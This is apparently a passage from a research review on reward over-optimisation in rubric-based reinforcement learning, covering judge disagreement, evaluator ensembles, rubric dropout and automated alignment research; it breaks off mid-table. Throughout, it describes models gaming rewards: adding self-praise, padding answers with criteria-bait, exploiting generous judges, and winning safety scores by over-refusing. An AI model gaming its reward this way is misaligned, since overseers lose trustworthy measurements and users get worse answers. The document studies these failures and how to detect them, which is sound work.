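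The rubric studies below train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

### How the reference score rises and falls

The pattern was known before rubrics became popular. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, who were too expensive. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised a language model against each of them. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

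For best-of-*n* selection, the large model's score followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant *α* sets the initial gain and *β* sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With invented constants of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| Candidates | KL divergence | *d* | Reference score |
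|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with *β* log *d* in place of *βd* fitted better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

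Language models trained against larger proxy reward models lost less of the gain. The size of the language model itself mattered little, since versions with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

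*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Doubling it would then require raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. When Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the reference, the predicted square-root-logarithmic form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

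### Two judges with the same rubric

In these experiments, the small reward model's scores differed from the large one's because the small model had learned preferences imperfectly. Rubric training poses a different problem, because both judges are general language models given the same written criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They used the weak, cheap GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

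Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | New credits rejected, medicine | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
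| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of what the model learned late in training with the weak judge earned credit only from that judge. Larger models had the same problem. In medicine, the rejected share rose by about 25 points for versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues' figures show that some of the weak judge's gains transferred to the panel, although they write that the gains did not transfer. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and was still 0.360 at step 450. In science, it went from 0.302 to 0.357 and then 0.353. The model made real progress early and then stopped, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

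The disadvantage of training on the weak judge is clearer on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. Physicians wrote its criteria, and GPT-4.1 was the judge in this study. The untrained model scored 0.214. At step 200, the model trained on the weak judge scored 0.293 and the one trained on the strong judge scored 0.303, so the weak judge had produced 88% of the strong judge's gain. By step 450 the scores were 0.277 and 0.316, and that share had fallen to 62%. A developer who compared the two judges only at step 200 would have seen little reason to pay for the better one.

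Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference, on benchmarks that differed from the training data. In medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. (Their remedy, leaving out random criteria at each step, reduced the decline without stopping it.)

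The weak judge's mistakes in this study were almost all too generous. At the end of training, it rejected at most 3.1% of criteria that the reference accepted. Training rewards a model for finding generous mistakes, but not for repeating answers that a judge has wrongly marked down.

### What a strong judge leaves unsolved

Even GPT-OSS-120B credited some criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 such cases from all their runs by the kind of mistake:

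- In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often, so using one strong judge to check another may miss mistakes that both make.

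The rubric can also be flawed. On the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it compared answers without the rubric. The panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubric-free comparison was somewhat biased against these answers, because the judges were told to mark down a response that lists many items and gets several wrong, and training had produced responses much like that.

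*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the criteria by keeping the evaluation judge the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, based on detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, based on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered a prompt that said just "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

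A weighted sum allows this because an answer can make up for a missing decision with easy extras. The researchers showed the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved it by about 1 point. When they grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit only for meeting a whole group, the final appropriateness score was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Making answers 42% shorter hardly helped, which suggests length was not the main cause.

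### Why a constant bias cannot separate the curves

When a training judge's score rises and a reference judge's score falls, one might suspect that the reference judge is simply harsher. But harshness alone can't explain it. Let *q* be the true average quality of a model's answers, and let *a* and *b* be the errors of judges A and B, so that their scores are *q* + *a* and *q* + *b*. Between two checkpoints, the scores change by

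ΔA = Δ*q* + Δ*a* and ΔB = Δ*q* + Δ*b*.

If both errors are constant, Δ*a* and Δ*b* are zero, and both scores change by exactly Δ*q*. A harsh judge's curve may lie 30 points below a lenient judge's, but the two rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues therefore treat divergence between the curves as the evidence of exploitation and don't interpret the size of the gap.

A constant bias wouldn't affect GRPO training either. The method subtracts the group's average reward, so adding 0.2 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

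Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't make the reference score fall either, because regressional Goodhart only shrinks the gain. Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed errors can have worse effects.

The argument does not cover every fixed habit of a judge. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria. When the share of answers that truly meet the first criterion rises by 10 percentage points, judge A's pass rate on it rises by 9 points and judge B's by 3. On the second criterion, the same change raises A's pass rate by 3 points and B's by 9. If training raises the true share for the first criterion by 10 points and lowers it for the second by 10, A's average score rises by 3 points and B's falls by 3, even though the true average and both judges' habits are unchanged.

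The divergence also doesn't show which judge's errors have changed. If A's score rises by 10 points and B's falls by 5, quality may have fallen by 5 while A's score became 15 points too high. Quality may instead have risen by 10 while B's score became 15 points too low, perhaps because B marks down a style that the model has adopted.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that the model was exploiting the training judge. Every science answer from this stage also reached the length limit, so the reference score may have fallen partly because answers stopped mid-sentence.

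### Training against a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the question of which judge was at fault by planting the fault themselves. They treat a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The researchers used an ordinary judge's score as a stand-in for true quality, which nobody can observe directly. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The bonus depends on the answer, so a model can learn to earn it.

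They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one bias at a time. In six of the eight combinations, the favoured feature spread through the high-scoring answers, and the total reward diverged from the ordinary judge's score, which stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format in health answers, possibly because it rarely did either by chance.

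The exploitation began at widely varying points. Wang and colleagues compared the starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
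| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. The early part of a run is therefore a poor guide to the rest. Comparing the two scores at step 400 would have shown no problem in either self-praise run.

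Exploitation hurt performance on HealthBench. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training. But not every outside benchmark showed a drop. The self-praising model from the instruction task scored well below the unbiased one on a test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may give higher scores to the same patterns that the training rewarded.

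Self-praise can also raise scores when nobody has planted a bias towards it in the grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained high rubric scores by claiming to be correct or to comply with the rubric. Their scores fell when a judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the start of exploitation from the training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read the model's chain of thought at fixed checkpoints missed three of the six. The agent probably did better because it could compare early answers with late ones, whereas a closing line of self-praise looks harmless in a single answer.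 All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

### Whether the reference judge is right

Researchers can tell which judge is wrong when they planted the bias themselves. For ordinary judges, the best available check is how well they agree with people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails.

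| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks. It also agreed with them better than the weak judge did, which supports the panel's verdict on that judge. But the strong training judge matched the experts as well as the panel did. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

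The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained models. Their grades are evidence that the panel agrees with people on answers from models that weren't trained on either judge's scores. Optimisation may weaken that agreement, just as it weakens agreement between two judges. The experts did not mark the long, criterion-filled answers on which the panel and the weak judge disagreed most.

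*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much a result can depend on the choice of reference judge. Two judges compared the same answers from trained and untrained models, without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek preferred it in 1.2% and GPT in 90.3%. A researcher using only DeepSeek would have reported that training greatly improved the science answers, while one using only GPT would have reported that it made them much worse.

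Mahmoud and colleagues also measured progress without a reference judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, this probability should approach the probability with the rubric. In the weak-judge runs, the gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Two different methods therefore give about the same end point for real progress. The second method relies on the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

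Agreement with human ratings can become a misleading target. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an optimiser rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores for computer code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best version.

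### A diagnostic that failed along with the reward

Training a model on a simple formula instead of a judge's scores can still make its answers less accurate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, without a judge or rubric. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of answers in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

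The reward favoured responses too long to fit within the 256-token limit, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end, so the answer line may have been cut off as responses grew longer. Sahoo and Shenk would need to test the model at a higher limit to distinguish this from a learned tendency not to answer.

They had also designed a diagnostic called the Confidence Theater Score, meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks, whether or not it is right. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the same three features as the reward. With their settings, length dominates, and even a two-word answer scores 0.445. During training, the average response grew from 107 words, a length that scores about 0.90, to 193 words, which scores about 0.985, so nearly every response ended up close to the maximum.

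A developer could still have taken the rise in the average score as a warning. But the score no longer distinguished one response from another, and its link with correctness had been weak from the start. It also agreed with the reward under optimisation, rising with it because both counted words. Accuracy, which the reward did not measure, showed the problem at once.

The citation check did not favour longer answers as the reward did, but it failed because it tested only whether case names had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found after training passed, but an invented case with a plausible name would pass too. Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking citations up in a legal database instead.

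### How far the results apply to safety metrics

These studies trained models on scores for general answer quality, instruction following or the appearance of legal expertise, and none trained on a metric of refusal, bias or honesty. They are good evidence that judges can start to disagree under reinforcement learning, but they don't show how often this happens with safety judges.

The medical results come closest to testing safety metrics. The fall in appropriateness is a safety failure in the ordinary sense, because burying an emergency referral could harm a patient. Mahmoud and colleagues also report two measures that a developer might both label "safety". In the strong-judge medical run, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria met by the answers increased from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the panel's safety rating, given without the rubric, went from 5.76 to 5.61 out of 7. On HealthBench, the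 share of disclaimer criteria met increased from 45.4% to 56.2%, and the panel's rating went from 5.11 to 5.14. The model learned to add disclaimers, but the judges saw almost no change in safety. The ratings started fairly high and had limited room to improve, but the 35-point gain on the disclaimer criteria would still have given the false impression that the answers had become much safer.

The two causes of disagreement probably affect safety metrics to different degrees. Any judge that supplies the reward may mistakenly score some answers too generously, including when it grades refusals. But a model can trade an important criterion for several easy ones only when the metric adds up many criteria, so this can't happen on a refusal benchmark that gives one verdict per answer.

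These studies used online reinforcement learning, so their optimisation pressure is more realistic than that in the faithfulness experiments of Sun and colleagues. But Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they never trained a model on the panel's scores, which would have required three frontier models to mark every answer. The recovered share can't be calculated without knowing how much that training would have improved the panel's scores.

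## Does optimising several metrics at once keep them in agreement?

Optimising several metrics at once makes gains more likely to carry over to a metric outside the set, but only to the extent that the metrics have different errors. If they share an error, a model can raise its scores on all of them by exploiting it. The strongest evidence that optimising several metrics helps is an August 2026 study in which AI agents trained models against several safety benchmarks at once. Its results also include cases where several metrics shared a flaw.

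### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidate models. True quality is normally distributed among them with a standard deviation of 1, and each metric equals true quality plus a normally distributed error that also has a standard deviation of 1. With a single metric, the winner's true quality is on average 2.29 above the mean, and its score overstates that quality by an average of another 2.29.

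Now suppose the developer averages four metrics with independent errors. A candidate that is lucky on one metric will probably not be lucky on the other three, so the errors mostly cancel. The winner's expected quality rises to 2.90, and the overstatement shrinks to 0.72.

In the second case, all four metrics have the same error, perhaps because each uses a judge that overrates confident prose. Their average is then identical to any one of them, so the developer gains nothing from the other three.

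| Metrics averaged | Correlation between errors | Winner's quality | Overstatement | Average disagreement (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.29 | 2.29 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.54 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this situation in general. If *J* metrics have errors with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the error in their average has variance

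*σ*² × [1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*].

The first term shrinks as the developer adds metrics, but the second approaches *ρσ*². With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of metrics is equivalent to only two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real evaluation models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low because they measured the errors against another model's scores, and they prove that noise in such reference scores is indistinguishable from an error that all the metrics share.

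In the last column of the table, the four metrics agree perfectly, yet they protect the developer least. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the metrics' scores alone. If a candidate's true quality were one point lower and every metric's error one point higher, the scores would not change. Only outside evidence, such as an answer that a program can check, can distinguish the two possibilities.

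They tested this on school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. Using five evaluation models instead of one to choose among 32 answers raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overstatement. More elaborate ways of combining the five scores did no better than a plain average. The gain is small partly because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so often none of the 32 answers was correct.

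### Reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues had already tried combining evaluators to protect reward models. They trained five small reward models on the same data from different random seeds and used a much larger reward model as the reference. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five models. In some runs they also reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

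Using ensembles of reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers raised the final reference score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's average score still led to over-optimisation, and the reference score peaked and then fell. Selecting by the lowest score or the penalised average avoided this. In reinforcement learning, these two methods prevented the fall only when combined with a KL penalty, but the penalty could be a twentieth of the size that a single reward model needed.

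The large reward model in this experiment had also produced the preference labels, which made the test easier for the ensemble than real human preferences would have. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of the three tasks in *Helping or Herding?* and found that ensembles gave less complete protection. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but pairs from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

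The average rank correlation between reward models also fell as reinforcement learning against one reward model went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. After this drop, agreement was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between those from the same run.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs gave better results than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But neither kind removed the errors that all its members shared. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

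### Dropping criteria at random

An ensemble requires extra reward models. Yang and colleagues tried to get a similar effect from a single rubric with Rubric Dropout. At each training step, the method removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair.

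The method changes how reliably answers win, but not which ones win on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting one 4-point criterion, while another leads by meeting four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is always 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

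For the eight-billion-parameter model, dropout hardly changed how high the reference judge's score rose, but it reduced the later decline.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Gap between judges, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
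| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Even with dropout, the reference score in science fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria left the score slightly below that of ordinary training, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

The smaller gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration once, but they ran 50% dropout twice on the medical task with a four-billion-parameter model. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. A two-point gain in medicine is smaller than the three-point difference between those runs, whereas the seven-point gain in science is much larger.

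Rubrics also contain near-duplicate criteria, which are a small-scale case of shared errors. If two criteria reward the same trick, dropping each with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. Group dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of runs on the medical task. In the earlier pair, independent dropout was 1.1 points ahead.

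Every version of the method still uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each criterion, so dropping criteria doesn't stop the judge from being too generous. When half the criteria were dropped in medicine, those that GPT-4o-mini credited but the reference judge rejected still made up 37.2% of all criteria, down from 40.4%.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most ambitious test of joint optimisation on safety metrics in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a model with two to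 seven billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and could not use benchmark data or a stronger model's outputs.

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counted as 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. The overall score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a large gain on one couldn't make up for no gain on another.

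For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios, talks with the model under test for one to five turns, and rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

- **Target benchmarks.** According to Anthropic, where much of the work took place, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception the figure was 82% in the main run and 85% on average over several runs.
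- **Held-out benchmarks.** The method with the highest target score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures.
- **Audits.** The chosen methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. In three-turn audits, the deception rating fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, and the rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1.
- **Larger models.** The held-out gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

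The agents' best methods also outscored the best proposals from 28 safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed, although the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

Training with the chosen methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguards mostly allowed these drops because, with 200 test questions, the check rejected a method only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

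To find out whether the number of targets mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with only one. A team that optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but on two others the gap widened by 11.9% and narrowed by 2.0%. Chen and colleagues also ran three teams on jailbreaks, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but its best method changed the average score on three unseen refusal benchmarks by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are good evidence that one benchmark was too few, but they don't show how many are enough or whether the geometric mean works better than an ordinary average.

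### Gains that did not carry over

Methods with better joint scores did not always do better in audits. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited only methods that had improved every target benchmark, chosen from different parts of the ranking.

| Position in the ranking | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
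| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method raised all its target benchmarks a little, yet the model became more deceptive in the audit. The highest-ranked methods did about as well in the audits as the middle-ranked ones. Higher benchmark scores may have stopped indicating better audit results, or the small models may have had little left to gain from half an hour of training. Audit results may also have kept improving by amounts too small to detect, since the comparison covers only four methods for each failure.

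The failure is clearer for sycophancy. In one experiment, the agents could test only methods that a judge considered surprising. The best of these scored higher than the best ordinary method on the target benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

Joint optimisation also produced uneven gains. The best ordinary sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark of biased feedback and 33.3% on questions from *ELEPHANT*. Its overall score was about 26% at most, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third benchmark. Merging models trained towards different faithfulness metrics similarly left one metric lagging the others.

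### A flaw common to several safety scores

A model that refuses everything can do well on every benchmark that rewards refusal. Adding more such benchmarks doesn't fix this, but adding a metric with the opposite flaw, which a model can do well on by complying with everything, does. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

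The same problem appeared when agents optimised ten safety ratings at once. Twelve agents spent a week training the model GLM-4-32B against Petri ratings for deception, self-harm, harassment and seven other dimensions. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined scale out of 100. A rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten dimensions, but it refused more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in this run, 69 involved excessive refusal.

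It isn't clear how much of that 48.0 came from refusing. The model's average rating for excessive refusal rose only from 1.01 to 1.87 on a ten-point scale, and the check allowed no measurable increase, so some of the improvement may have been real. But the rejected method scored better on nine of the ten ratings, and a developer who looked only at those ratings could have taken their agreement as confirmation that the method was better.

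### Evidence that shares its errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute apply the problem of shared errors to whole bodies of research. They argue that if AI agents produced most of the evidence that a new AI system is safe, even well-meaning agents could produce many studies that support one another and are wrong for the same reason.

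In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each of which suggests that the next model has no hidden goals. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption all ten share, the chance is at least 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such shared errors. Copies of an agent have the same weights and training, human reviewers have the same blind spots, and research projects use the same methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may not appear in any pairwise comparison, because several papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

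They also expect the remaining errors to be hard to spot. Training that rewards agents for convincing human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Once agents start to write their own metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that optimises against it.

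Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples, not an experiment, and it concerns a harder question than the one Chen and colleagues studied. No benchmark can directly establish whether a very capable model has hidden goals. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks measure, and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. Their success therefore doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues' argument, but that argument gives little reason to doubt that the agents improved most of the measured behaviours.

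Both accounts address how objective the benchmarks are. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner answered the concern about human error by saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides what works. The later version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance, and drops "reliably" from the title. The new wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade many of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and rated the audits, while other Claude models proposed the methods and checked them for cheating. If these models share a blind spot, they could miss the same fault at every stage.

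The agents used similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, five agents that started from five different human ideas soon converged on one family of methods. This is some evidence for the lack of independence that Bowkis and colleagues predict, although similar methods don't necessarily produce similar measurement errors.

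### How a held-out metric wears out

A held-out metric is informative because nothing in the optimisation depends on it. Once a developer uses it to choose between methods, the choice favours methods whose scores on it are too high, and the metric begins to act as a target. This can happen even if no model is trained on it.

A metric becomes less reliable under optimisation partly because of selection noise, which testing on new items removes. The rest of the loss comes from persistent biases, such as a held-out judge's preference for long answers, which remain even when the items are new.

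Afrin and Shihab give a limit that covers both parts. If a metric's error has variance *v* and no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement for the best of *K* candidates is at most

√(2*v* log *K*),

apart from any constant bias. This grows slowly, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by only about 41%. But the limit applies to a search that learns from earlier scores only if each new candidate's error still averages zero, given everything the search has seen. A developer who notices that long answers do well and asks for more of them breaks this condition, because the next candidate's error is now likely to be positive.

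Agents that run research automatically can quickly make a held-out metric unreliable. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe agents at Amazon that repeatedly changed a recommendation system and used a held-out score to decide which changes to keep. One agent sorted books into nested groups and was scored on how similar the books in each group were. It raised the score by creating more groups, until many of the smallest groups contained a single book. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but none of the 15 runs met all three of their criteria. The criteria may have been incompatible, in which case optimising them together could not have made them agree.

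Chen and colleagues never showed the agents the held-out scores, and their claim of improvement on all ten failures concerns the methods with the highest target scores, not methods picked for their held-out results. They then used the held-out benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treat those benchmarks as validation data and Petri, which played no part in the choice, as the test. Kramár and colleagues had faced a similar problem when they used held-out metrics to guide their repairs between AlphaEvolve runs.

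Petri was no longer an independent check in the later experiments. It supplied the target score for the week-long runs on larger models, and when Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of that version's gap to a perfect audit, close to the released model's 72%. Because Petri was the target, the 65% measures how well the agent could raise the Petri score. Testing whether the gains transfer would require a metric that the agent had not been optimising.

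## When two metrics disagree, how can one tell which is wrong?

Researchers can't tell from the two scores alone which metric is wrong, or whether either is. They need other evidence, such as examples whose correct order they already know, expert judgement, or the model's behaviour in real use. The best evidence to collect depends on which explanation of the disagreement they want to test.

### Four explanations

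Suppose a developer trains a model against metric A, and the model's score rises by 6 points on A but falls by 2 on a held-out metric, B.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Noise | The disagreement disappears with more items and repeated runs |
| The property has several real parts | The disagreement persists, and experts confirm both the gain on A and the loss on B |
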